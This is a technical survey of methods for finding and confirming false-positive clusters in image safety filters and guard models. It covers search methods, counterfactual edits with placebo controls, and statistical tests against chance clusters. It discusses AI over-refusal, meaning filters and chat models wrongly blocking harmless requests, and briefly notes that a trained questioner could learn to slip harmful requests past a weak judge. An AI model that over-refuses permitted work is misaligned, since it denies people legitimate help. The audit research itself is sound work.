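To see whether the images could repair PaliGemma, Augustin and colleagues trained it further on 200 DASH images and 400 pictures of the real object for each class. They held back one cluster per object for testing. In a second run, they replaced some of the real-object pictures with pictures from the Objects365 training set.

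| | Before | First run | Second run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct "no" on the held-back clusters | 0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| Real objects recognised | 81.1% | 76.0% | 85.1% |

The starting figure is 0% because DASH keeps only images that fool the model. The first run fixed more of the errors but made the model miss more real objects. The second did not increase these misses, but it fixed fewer errors and lowered the average score on general questions about images from 70.4% to 69.5%. Captions also became slightly worse. For a safety filter, missing real objects would mean letting violations through, so the developer would have to include real violations in the training and then measure the catch rate again.

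### What a version for safety filters would need

Nobody appears to have published a DASH-style search for the false positives of an image safety filter, so applying the method to filters is only a proposal. A language model could easily write descriptions of harmless scenes that resemble a banned category, much as one did for the prompts Cheng and colleagues used to measure over-refusal. The optimisation would replace the probability of "yes" with the filter's probability of "unsafe". This requires the filter's gradients, which outsiders rarely have, but they could still use DASH-LLM, which needs only the filter's verdicts.

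The difficult part is replacing the object detector. OWLv2 detects visible objects and is separate from the models under test, but no equally independent detector exists for policy violations. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a second classifier on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%. Relying on even the best of these to identify violations would be risky, particularly if it made the same mistakes as the tested filter.

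A search near the edge of a policy makes the judge's errors more damaging. Suppose a search for false alarms about nudity retrieves 10,000 images, of which 2,000 really break the rule. The filter flags 1,900 of those and 160 of the 8,000 harmless ones. The search keeps the flagged images that the judge considers harmless. The table compares two judges whose errors are unrelated to the filter's:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
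|---|---:|---:|
| Share of violations the judge passes | 10% | 1% |
| Share of harmless images the judge passes | 90% | 60% |
| Real violations kept | 190 | 19 |
| Real false positives kept | 144 | 96 |
| Share of kept images that are false positives | 43% | 83% |

The lenient judge classifies 90% of the images correctly, yet more than half of the images it keeps are real violations. The strict judge gives much cleaner results, which is why DASH sets a low confidence limit for its detector. But a strict judge would probably discard images of swimwear, breastfeeding and classical nudes, where false-positive clusters are likely.

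One way around this is to divide the policy into questions that a detector can answer. A photograph of food with no person in it is very unlikely to break a rule against nudity, so a person detector with a low confidence threshold could provide an independent check on such pictures. It would have been enough to find the false positives on sausages and doughnuts. It would be useless for portraits, where the best option is probably to have a person label a few images per round, as in AdaVision. This is slower, but the person can apply the written policy.

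Searching a web collection for neighbours of images flagged as sexual could retrieve images of child sexual abuse. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of web datasets, reports that researchers found thousands of such images in LAION-5B, some of which LAION's own NSFW classifier had missed. A developer would therefore need a cleaned collection, legal advice and strict limits on what staff see. But if the makers of a collection cleaned it by removing everything that an NSFW classifier flagged, they also removed that classifier's false positives. A similar filter would then seem to make fewer mistakes than it does.

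### Generating combinations systematically

Image generators can produce harmless scenes that are rare or missing on the web. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's team generates difficult images to train a safety classifier, but the team does this to strengthen the classifier rather than to map its false positives.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, show what a systematic map might look like, although they tested image generators instead of filters. Their method, FailureAtlas, combines 758 things, such as "dog" or "table", with 437 attributes, including colours, materials, lighting and art styles. It tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. For each combination, the generator makes 25 images and a vision-language model checks whether they show what the prompt asked for. A combination counts as a failure if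 fewer than 80% of its images pass.

This gives about 7.4 million possible combinations, so FailureAtlas takes two shortcuts. If a generator can't draw a screwdriver, the method doesn't test red screwdrivers. It also trains a small model to predict which combinations will fail and tests those first, which finds failures roughly twice as fast. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it tested 439,467 combinations and found 247,430 failures. For the newer SDXL Turbo, it tested about 1.04 million combinations and found 439,942 failures. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 search alone required about 11 million images.

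To audit a filter, a developer could run it on the generated images and count the flags for each harmless combination. The first shortcut would need to change, because an extra attribute can make a false alarm less likely. For example, a filter might often flag pictures of "a woman" but rarely "a woman in a winter coat", and a search that stopped at "a woman" would miss the effect of clothing. The developer might also need more images per slice. Twenty-five are enough to notice that a filter flags a third of a slice, but at an FPR of 4% they would produce only one flag on average.

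Generated images often don't show what the prompt describes, as in the many failures that Chen and colleagues found. Some may also be unsafe, as happened with OVERT's harmless prompts. A judge would have to check the images as well as the prompts, and the developer should confirm any cluster with real photographs, as DASH does.

### Testing hypotheses in words

Simple combinations can't express every cause of error. "Bicycle" plus "partly hidden" doesn't tell us what is hiding the bicycle. GH-ESD, the method from Zhang and colleagues at Apple, instead tests full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". To score how well a description fits the relevant region of an image, it uses a vision-language model's raw scores *z* for "yes" and "no":

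fit = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.73 for false positives and missed objects together, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD's descriptions covered 90% of the known error slices, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%.

A developer can easily use GH-ESD's descriptions to search other image collections, though GH-ESD doesn't collect new images itself. Zhang and colleagues used the description about bicycles to find similar cases in COCO's training images and gave those cases more weight in further training. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary further training. A developer could similarly use a description of a suspected false-positive cluster to search a web collection or prompt an image generator.

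### Training a model to find the errors

The methods so far follow a fixed search procedure. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead train a "questioner" by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The questioner looks at an image and writes questions for the model under test. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The reward is

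*R* = λ₁(*d*₁ + *d*₂) · *V* · (1 − *A*) − λ₂(1 − *V*).

*V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The questioner therefore earns a reward only for a valid question that the tested model gets wrong. The terms *d*₁ and *d*₂ increase the reward for questions that differ in meaning from earlier successes on the same image and for questions with uncommon opening words. λ₁ and λ₂ set the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

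On 1,000 COCO images, the tested model wrongly answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions and 39.9% of those from the best method that didn't use reinforcement learning. Without the two diversity terms, the error rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many...". A newer, larger test model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got only 29.4% wrong, though a larger questioner raised this to 39.0%.

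For a guard model, the questioner could write harmless requests to accompany harmless images and earn a reward whenever the guard blocked a pair. Some repetition would be useful, because a template that keeps triggering the guard probably points to a false-positive cluster. The developer could record the template and then penalise it so that the search moves on.

The judge would again be the weak point. Jain and colleagues measured their results with a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, and people agreed with its verdicts on whether an answer was wrong only 75% of the time. A questioner trained on an unreliable safety judge's verdicts could learn to write harmful requests that the judge misclassifies as harmless.

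The closest published searches in AI safety use text prompts to test chat models' refusals. *ORFuzz* (2025) starts with harmless prompts that models are known to refuse, rewrites them, and favours the kinds of rewriting that have worked best so far. A judge model tuned to match human opinion decides whether each new refusal is a mistake. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) also evolves prompts over several rounds, and reached high refusal rates after only five. Starting from known refusals is efficient, but it probably finds mostly variations on known problems. To find something as unexpected as the Dungeons & Dragons statistics in Anthropic's traffic, a developer would do better to start some searches from ordinary requests.

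## Can edited images show what triggered the filter?

Suppose a search finds a cluster of harmless portraits of people in beige tops, and the filter flags 15% of them, a much higher rate than for other portraits. This shows that beige tops and flags are correlated, but not what causes the flags. The colour may be the cause, since a beige top can look like bare skin. But the people in beige may also more often be women, or the photographs may more often be close-ups in soft light.

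Editing the photos can distinguish between these explanations. The developer recolours the tops, leaves everything else alone and runs the filter again. The sitter, the pose and the light are the same in both copies, so they can't explain a change in the filter's result. The Guardian's test with the bra used this method on one man and a few photographs, and image editors now let a developer use it on thousands of pictures.

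### Automating the edits

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built an early pipeline in which nobody has to choose the edits by hand. A captioning model first describes an image, for example as a hockey puck on a wooden table. A language model then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture, such as a painting instead of a photograph. Stable Diffusion redraws the original image to fit the new caption. Finally, the classifier under test labels both versions, and the pipeline reports

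change = accuracy on edited images − accuracy on originals.

The edits are meant to preserve the true label, so the pipeline discards any caption edit too close in meaning to that label. It also uses CLIP embeddings to check that the image changed in the same direction as the caption.

Four classifiers lost between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points of accuracy on edited photographs from 15 ImageNet categories. Changing the background had the largest effect. Prabhu and colleagues then grouped similar edits and ranked the groups by how much they changed the classifier's confidence. They found that a classifier's ability to recognise a dog sled depended on the breed of dog, and in one picture it failed when schnauzers replaced the huskies. A filter's developer could use the same ranking to discover an unsuspected trigger, such as clothing colour.

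Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits and, on average, found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. But some edits also made unrequested changes. Turning a "woman" into a "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles, and the word "stylish" sometimes added make-up. If a filter reacts to the make-up, its developer could wrongly conclude that it reacts to the clothes.

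### Edits that remove a violation

*SafetyPairs* applied image editing to safety, but its edits are meant to change the correct verdict. It started with unsafe images from LlavaGuard, a collection in which each image comes with a written policy and an explanation of how the image breaks it. For each image, GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for removing the violation, such as replacing a child's lit cigarette with a pencil, and roughly five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. An editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, attempted each edit four times, and GPT-4o answered the questions about every result.

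This check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then reviewed the rest themselves and rejected 23% of those, leaving about one edit in five (0.28 × 0.77 ≈ 0.22). The result was 1,510 pairs, each with one unsafe image and one safe one.

GPT-4o classified 63.1% of these images correctly, compared with 68.1% on the source data. That looks like evidence that the safe twins confuse it, but the accuracy and recall figures for each model imply a more complicated picture:

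| Model | Violations caught, source (%) | Violations caught, pairs (%) | FPR, source (%) | FPR, pairs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 69.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| QwenVL (3B) | 67.4 | 61.7 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 46.8 | 37.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 51.2 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 9.4 |

Most of the lost accuracy came from missed violations. GPT-4o's FPR rose by three points, but the FPR of six of the eight models in the full comparison stayed level or fell. The unsafe images in the pairs come from the same collection as the source data, so the lower catch rate probably reflects which images could be edited successfully. Images are easier to make safe when the violation depends on one small detail, which is also easier to miss.

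The pairs are more informative when both verdicts are read together. The most common error was calling both images safe, and the rarest was getting both wrong. The second most common was flagging both, even though the violation had been removed from one. Something else in the picture, such as the setting or the people, may have been enough to trigger the flag.

Some of the "both flagged" errors may not be errors, though. One of the worked examples given to GPT-4o describes a masked attacker cornering a man with a knife, and the suggested fix replaces the knife with a baseball bat. The edited image is then judged on whether the knife is gone and the bat is there. An image could pass both checks and still break a rule against violence. The human reviewers checked whether each image matched its instruction, and if they checked nothing else, they could have missed such cases.

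The pairs also helped with training. The researchers trained linear classifiers on image embeddings, using 2 to 32 examples per class, and included the edited safe versions of the unsafe images. These classifiers did better on unseen LlavaGuard images than ones trained on unpaired examples, both in F1 and across all thresholds. This is probably because the safe version of an unsafe image helps the classifier learn which parts of the image are harmless.

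### Edits that should change nothing

To audit false positives, a developer needs the opposite kind of edit, one that should leave the verdict unchanged. For example, changing the colour of a top from beige to blue shouldn't affect whether a portrait violates a policy against nudity. If the portrait is harmless and the filter flags only one version, that flag is a false positive.

Suppose the developer has 400 harmless portraits of people in beige tops, and the filter flags 60 of them. After an editor recolours the tops to blue, 42 of those flags disappear and 4 new ones appear, which leaves 22. The FPR falls from 15.0% to 5.5%, so the estimated effect of the colour change is −9.5 percentage points.

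McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the portraits whose verdict stayed the same. If the colour made no difference, flags should appear about as often as they disappear, so the test compares the number that disappeared, *b*, with the number that appeared, *c*:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (42 − 4)² / (42 + 4) ≈ 31.4.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 31 or more less than once in ten million. A developer who tests many attributes needs a stricter threshold than 3.84. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −12.7 to −6.3 points.

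The test rules out chance but not the editor. Any edit sends the picture through an image model, which may smooth the skin or blur the background, and the filter could be reacting to that. The remedy is a placebo edit, in which the same editor re-renders the portrait with the top still beige. Suppose the placebo makes 9 flags disappear and 7 appear:

| Edit | Flags lost | Flags gained | Flagged afterwards | Change in FPR | McNemar's statistic |
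|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beige to blue | 42 | 4 | 22 | −9.5 points | 31.4 |
| Beige to beige (placebo) | 9 | 7 | 58 | −0.5 points | 0.25 |

Re-rendering flips 16 verdicts, probably for portraits that were already near the threshold, but the flips nearly cancel out. About 9 points remain attributable to the colour itself. The cleanest test compares the two edited copies of each portrait, because both went through the editor. The table doesn't show how many portraits are flagged in both copies, but even with the smallest possible overlap, the statistic would be about 21.

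The developer should edit all 400 portraits, not just the 60 that the filter flagged. If the developer edited only the flagged ones, the placebo would remove 9 of the 60 flags and could add none, so it would appear to fix 15% of the false positives.

Even a clean result leaves some doubt about whether beige triggers the filter or blue makes it less likely to flag an image. Recolouring the tops green or white would help to settle this, because either colour should also reduce the flags if beige is the trigger. Another useful check would be to start with portraits in blue tops and recolour the tops beige, which should produce flags. If the filter returns a score, the developer can compare scores as well as verdicts and detect effects too small to change the verdict.

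### How much do placebo edits change in practice?

Prabhu and colleagues ran an early placebo test in LANCE by putting the original photographs through the editing process without changing the captions. No classifier's accuracy moved by more than 0.4 points. This is reassuring, but accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts flip in both directions, as they do in the beige-to-beige example.

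A more sensitive measure compares the answers image by image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answer probabilities move after an edit, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different). As a placebo, the researchers told the editor to preserve an image's content instead of removing an object. Removing an object moved the probabilities more than re-rendering alone did, so the editor's side effects can't explain the whole shift. Without a placebo, auditors would attribute any shift caused by re-rendering to the intended edit.

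Another way to deal with this is to regenerate the unchanged images too, so that both sides of the comparison come from the same image model. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used this approach. Its results also suggest that clothing colour is one of the easier attributes to test. The researchers accepted 120 of 135 colour edits (88.9%), but only 110 of 302 edits (36.4%) that changed the number of something, such as an animal's legs.

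### What else the editor changes

A placebo can cancel only the side effects it shares with the real edit. Changes in skin tone are a particular worry. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available editors to show people in roles such as doctor or wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin, yet skin came out lighter in 62% to 71% of the 5,040 edited portraits. The figure was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black sitters and 44% for White sitters.

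Vision-language models made those judgements, and human raters saw a smaller change. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the humans averaged about 3.2 and the models 3.5 to 3.6 for the same images. Recolouring a top is also a smaller edit than changing someone's occupation. Still, if an editor lightens people's skin whenever it turns a top blue, any effect of the lighter skin will look like an effect of the blue top in the paired test. Recolouring the top a barely different beige might be a better placebo, because it gives the editor a real task.

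More detailed instructions may also help prevent unwanted changes. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the sitter's visible features to the prompt, one editor's unwanted changes to apparent race fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black sitters and by 0.06 for White sitters. Wording can also have less predictable effects. In an example from *Causal-Adapter* (2025), making a man "old" added glasses with one prompt but not with another.

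### Changing only the face

Skin tone is harder to test than clothing. An image-editing model asked to darken a person's skin may also change the hair, nose or lighting, because these are correlated with skin tone in its training images.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They built their dataset, FOCUS, from 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro to edit each photograph into ten versions, covering five racial groups and two genders, and instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, background and lighting. Across the resulting 480 images, the edits mainly changed the face, where the average measured change was 0.141, compared with 0.022 elsewhere.

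The faces also changed in unintended ways. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. A smile might affect how a model judges someone, so Chen and colleagues repeated one analysis without those images. The pattern of results hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.94). A safety auditor could run the same check for any side effect that a person or model can label.

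Changing the editor had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the study with an OpenAI editor on 12 of the photographs. For each occupation, they compared the gender gaps in three models' guesses about salary and education. In half of the combinations of model and question, the gap ran in the same direction with both editors for only three of the six occupations, which is no better than chance. Six occupations is a small sample, and Chen and colleagues see the broad pattern of disparities as robust. But an auditor who wants to know which group a filter treats worse should probably use at least two editors.

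FOCUS tested models' opinions about people's income, education and approachability, not safety filters. But when models had to choose which of two versions of a person they would rather ask for directions, 35% of the comparisons gave no usable result, mostly because the model refused. The share of usable comparisons differed by about 11% between racial groups, even though the two pictures in each comparison came from the same photograph.

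FOCUS has two drawbacks for an audit of skin tone. Its edits change facial features along with skin tone, so the audit can't separate their effects. The edits also leave the rest of the body mostly unchanged, while a nudity filter may respond more to bare arms and shoulders than to a face. To isolate skin tone, a developer would have to adjust all visible skin and then have people check that the features and lighting had stayed the same. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) takes a similar approach to edits of apparent sex, with a guideline based on ten attributes.

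*Beyond Target Scores* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection to edited medical images. Painting the signs of a disease into an X-ray is not the same as giving the patient the disease, so the edited image doesn't show what would really have happened. This matters less for a filter, because its only input is pixels and the developer wants to know how it responds to them, not what the sitter would have looked like with different ancestry.

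### Checking where the picture changed

People can't inspect every edit in a large audit, so some of the checking has to be automatic. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that works well for local edits. A language model identifies the target, such as the top, from the edit instruction. An object detector and a segmentation model then outline it. A program aligns the original and edited pictures to cancel small shifts, then counts the changed pixels. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed.

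Edits that fail the check get one more attempt, and about a fifth of them then pass. Ding and colleagues compared the check with two people's judgements of 128 edits. It agreed with one person on 89.8% of the edits and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%.

The 30% limit is too loose for a filter audit. If a top fills a quarter of a portrait, the editor could change an area outside the top equal to 22% of the whole picture and still pass, which is enough to give the sitter a different face. A developer could add a second outline around the face and other visible skin and allow almost no change inside it.

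Discarding bad edits can distort the result. In the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed the filters. If portraits with bare shoulders are harder to edit, the audit will include fewer of them, and its estimate will apply only to the portraits that remain. The developer should at least compare the original FPR of the portraits that were kept with that of the portraits that were discarded.

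Edits can also fail unnoticed, which causes the opposite problem. Seo and colleagues describe "soft erasure", in which the editor returns a plausible picture but barely makes the requested change. If a fifth of the tops that were supposed to be turned blue are still beige, the measured effect will be too small. Vision-language models may miss these failures, since they rated the edits as more successful than people did.

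Art style needs a different check, because turning a photograph into a painting changes nearly every pixel. It can also change the content. Broad brushstrokes might erase a swimsuit's straps, and the painting could then break the nudity rule even though the photograph did not. Questions like those in *SafetyPairs* are more useful, such as whether the person is still wearing a swimsuit and whether there are still two people in the picture. In LANCE's human study, the original label remained plausible for 93% of edits to the type of picture and 99% of edits to an adjective. A re-rendered photograph would again serve as the placebo.

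### When the editor has its own filter

Commercial image editors also run safety filters, which can refuse the edits an auditor needs. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* found that the Gemini and GPT editors blocked more than a tenth of harmless edits to safe pictures with themes close to a risk. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies how to provoke such refusals on purpose, reports that these services are strictest about sexual content.

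The missing edits are unlikely to be a random sample, because a portrait that one filter mistakes for nudity is more likely to be blocked by another. Suppose the editor refuses 30 of the 60 flagged portraits in beige and none of the others. The original FPR among the remaining 370 is then only 8.1%, and the audit cannot test half of the false positives. A developer can avoid this by running an openly available editor, such as FLUX or Qwen-Image-Edit, on the company's own machines. For clothing colour, ordinary photo-editing software would also work, since it can shift the hue inside an outline without redrawing anything.

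### Searching for the change that flips the verdict

The developer needs a suspect before ordering an edit. Some algorithms work the other way round, starting with a flagged image *x* and searching for the nearest realistic image *x*′ that the filter would pass:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0 and *x*′ looking like a real picture.

Here *d* measures the difference between the images, and the filter flags an image when its score *f* is above zero.

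Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* why the smallest change that flips a classifier's verdict can mislead. Image classifiers have many local quirks, so the search may find a faint pattern that flips the verdict on one picture but doesn't show how the classifier treats others. Their method searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer such quirks. It also favours changes to a few features and blocks changes it has already found, so each new result must be different. For a classifier of blond hair, one edit darkened the hair and another added a beard.

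A beard has nothing to do with being blond, so it suggests that the classifier relies on a shortcut. If the same search kept darkening beige tops in wrongly flagged portraits, the filter might be reacting to clothing colour, which the developer could test with planned edits and a placebo.

### Was it the picture or the prompt?

A guard model often classifies an image and a prompt together. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of someone carving a pumpkin with a knife and writes "Make the cut deeper." If the guard blocks the request, the developer needs to know whether the knife, the word "cut" or the combination triggered the block.

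Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, have a method for this called Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA). It first searches for small edits to the image and text that together reverse the verdict. Here the edits might replace the knife with a spoon and "cut" with "colour". CMA then tests all four combinations. The scores below are invented log-odds of "unsafe", so the guard blocks anything above zero:

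| | Photograph with knife | Photograph with spoon |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Make the cut deeper" | 2 | −1 |
| "Make the colour deeper" | −2 | −3 |

Restoring only the knife to the version with both edits (−3) adds 1, and restoring only the word "cut" adds 2. Restoring both adds 5, which is 2 more than the separate effects combined. The image therefore accounts for 20% of the change, the text for 40% and their interaction for 40%. The guard would pass the knife image with the edited prompt and the spoon image with the original prompt, so a developer who tested the image and the prompt separately might never find the problem.

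Hasić and colleagues tested CMA on classifiers in which they had planted shortcuts. In one, a hospital's mark on a chest X-ray revealed the label. When the classifier relied on this mark, the image's average share of the attribution rose from 18.8% to 77.7%. CMA's edits also closely matched the mark's location, with an overlap of 0.84 out of 1. CMA needs the model's scores but not its gradients, and the team ran it on a commercial model through an API.

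CMA has not been tried on a safety filter, and it could miss false-positive clusters because it selects verdicts for review when the balance between image and text is unusual for that model. If a guard always reacts to the word "cut", that balance will look normal. A developer would do better to use another method to find a cluster and CMA only to explain the cases in it. Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, so a cluster of 1,000 blocked requests would take about 12 to 20 hours.

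## How can a developer tell a real cluster from a chance one?

Before spending 20 hours explaining a cluster of blocked requests, a developer should check that the cluster is real. It may be due to chance, its description may be wrong, or the reference judge may have labeled requests harmless when they break the policy. Testing on fresh data will reveal the first two problems, but not the third if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

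### Flukes

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless images of every kind, so it has no real false-positive clusters. A developer sorts 50,000 harmless images by appearance into 1,000 clusters of 50. The average cluster contains one flagged image, but about three clusters will contain five or more by luck. Their apparent FPR is at least 10%, five times the true rate. The images in each cluster look alike, so anyone who inspects the flagged ones will easily find something they have in common. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes an early slice-finding tool, notes that searching through many slices makes some look problematic by chance.

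Chance clusters are more common if the algorithm uses the flags to draw the clusters, as Domino does. About 1,000 of the 50,000 images are flagged. An algorithm that grouped images only by whether they were flagged could return 20 clusters of 50 images, each with an FPR of 100%. Real methods also require the images in a cluster to look alike, so they inflate the rates less, but it is hard to know by how much.

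The simplest check is to describe each suspicious cluster in words, collect 50 new harmless images that fit the description, and run the filter on them. If the true FPR is 2%, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the three clusters reaches five flags again. But 50 images are too few to confirm a real cluster reliably, because one with a true FPR of 10% would reach five flags only 57% of the time. With 200 new images and a minimum of ten flags, that cluster would pass more than 99% of the time, while a chance cluster with a true FPR of 2% would pass less than 1% of the time.

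If new images are hard to get, the developer can correct for the number of clusters tested. This requires each cluster's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many flags as observed. The Bonferroni correction sets the cutoff for these p-values by dividing the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk across 1,000 clusters, the cutoff is 0.00005, which a cluster of 50 images meets only if at least eight are flagged. A real cluster with an FPR of 10% would have that many flags only about 12% of the time.

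The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It tries to limit the expected share of flukes among the reported clusters to a chosen level *q*. The developer sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *q* · *r* / *L*,

then reports the first *r* clusters. With 1,000 clusters and *q* at 0.10, six flags are enough if at least five clusters have six or more. Chance alone would produce about half a cluster of that kind on average, so roughly one in ten of the five would be a fluke.

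Clusters can overlap. For example, "women" and "women eating" share images. According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), the procedure still works with overlapping groups if the sample is large and the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an image was flagged. If there is no limit on the groups an algorithm might propose, the paper recommends choosing the groups on one part of the data and testing them on the other.

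### Setting the threshold with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a correction for chance with a check on separate data. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long". The auditor splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the "lift", which is the error rate among examples with the property minus the error rate among the others.

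JANUS then makes decoys. It takes a property and shuffles its yes and no labels among the discovery examples, without changing how many there are of each. A decoy therefore has no real connection to the errors, and its lift shows how large a difference chance can produce. For a possible threshold τ, let *R* be the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in either direction, and let *D* be the number of decoys that reach it. With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, the estimated share of flukes is

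(*L*/*K*) · *D* / *R*.

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. Suppose a filter's developer has 40 properties, such as "contains food", and 1,000 decoys. At a threshold of three percentage points, 12 properties and 45 decoys pass, so the estimate is 0.04 × 45 / 12 = 15%, which is above the limit. At four points, 10 properties and 20 decoys pass, so the estimate is 8%. The developer then tests those ten properties on the holdout set, where each must show a difference in the same direction and of at least a minimum size, which Repantis and colleagues set at ten points.

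The developer must finalize the list before anyone looks at the discovery errors. To test clusters from Domino, a developer would therefore need three sets of images: one for Domino to search, one for discovery and one for the holdout check.

Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on the mistakes of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. In the first test, the model had to find a code in a document full of linked tables, and it got 102 of 160 questions right. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. The largest difference came from the number of table lookups needed to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of questions wrong when they needed three lookups, compared with 7.5% when they needed one. Four of the other confirmed properties were combinations that included the long chain of lookups, so they probably reflect the same weakness. The sixth was linked to fewer errors, with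 the model doing better when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115). Repantis and colleagues also ran **SliceLine**, a slice-search algorithm, on all three sets. SliceLine searches through combinations of known attributes and ranks them by a score that, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, takes account of both a slice's errors and its size. The two outputs look very different:

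| Test | Overall error rate | Error rate of SliceLine's groups | Properties confirmed by JANUS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linked tables | 36% | 88–95% | 6 of 10 |
| MuSiQue | 44% | 55–57% | 0 of 7 |
| LongBench v2 | 51% | 85–93% | 0 of 41 |

One of SliceLine's LongBench groups consisted of shorter documents that overlapped heavily with the question and mentioned few entities. The model got 93% of these wrong, but that alone doesn't show that the pattern is real, because SliceLine finds the groups that did worst in this sample, while JANUS is meant to find differences that are likely to appear again. The pattern could still be real, since SliceLine searched a different set of candidates and JANUS did not test this group.

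In another analysis of LongBench, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one beat 95% of the decoys. That property's lift fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 points in the holdout set.

JANUS isn't clearly better than older methods, though. A standard permutation test shuffles the data many times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. It confirmed the same properties as JANUS when combined with Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10% level and the same holdout check. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the standard method. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the 8.5% rate by more than half. A developer may as well use the standard test, along with the fixed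 list and the holdout set.

The larger problem is that JANUS misses many real patterns when it has so few examples. In simulations with one real pattern that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, it confirmed that pattern less than 10% of the time. The increase had to reach about 36 to 47 points, depending on the set-up, before JANUS found the pattern in 80% of runs. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model has no systematic weaknesses there.

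As with Domino's error gap, a ten-point minimum is too high for a filter with a low overall FPR. The filter's developer would need to lower it, perhaps to two or three points, and use at least several hundred images per slice. To see what the audit would miss, the developer could plant a cluster, for example by marking a random 5% of harmless dog pictures as flagged, and check whether the audit finds it.

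### Wrong descriptions

Even when the flagged images have something in common, a person can misidentify it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. They trained an image model to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices of photographs in which the model tended to miss the object. The researchers also made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors as a baseline.

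The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, with up to 20 photographs from each. For every group, they wrote down where they thought the model did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description. This produced 180 hypotheses. Three people saw each group, so 120 of the hypotheses were about the 40 slices from the two algorithms.

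To test each hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to find photographs that resembled its description and picked out up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
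|---|---:|---:|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

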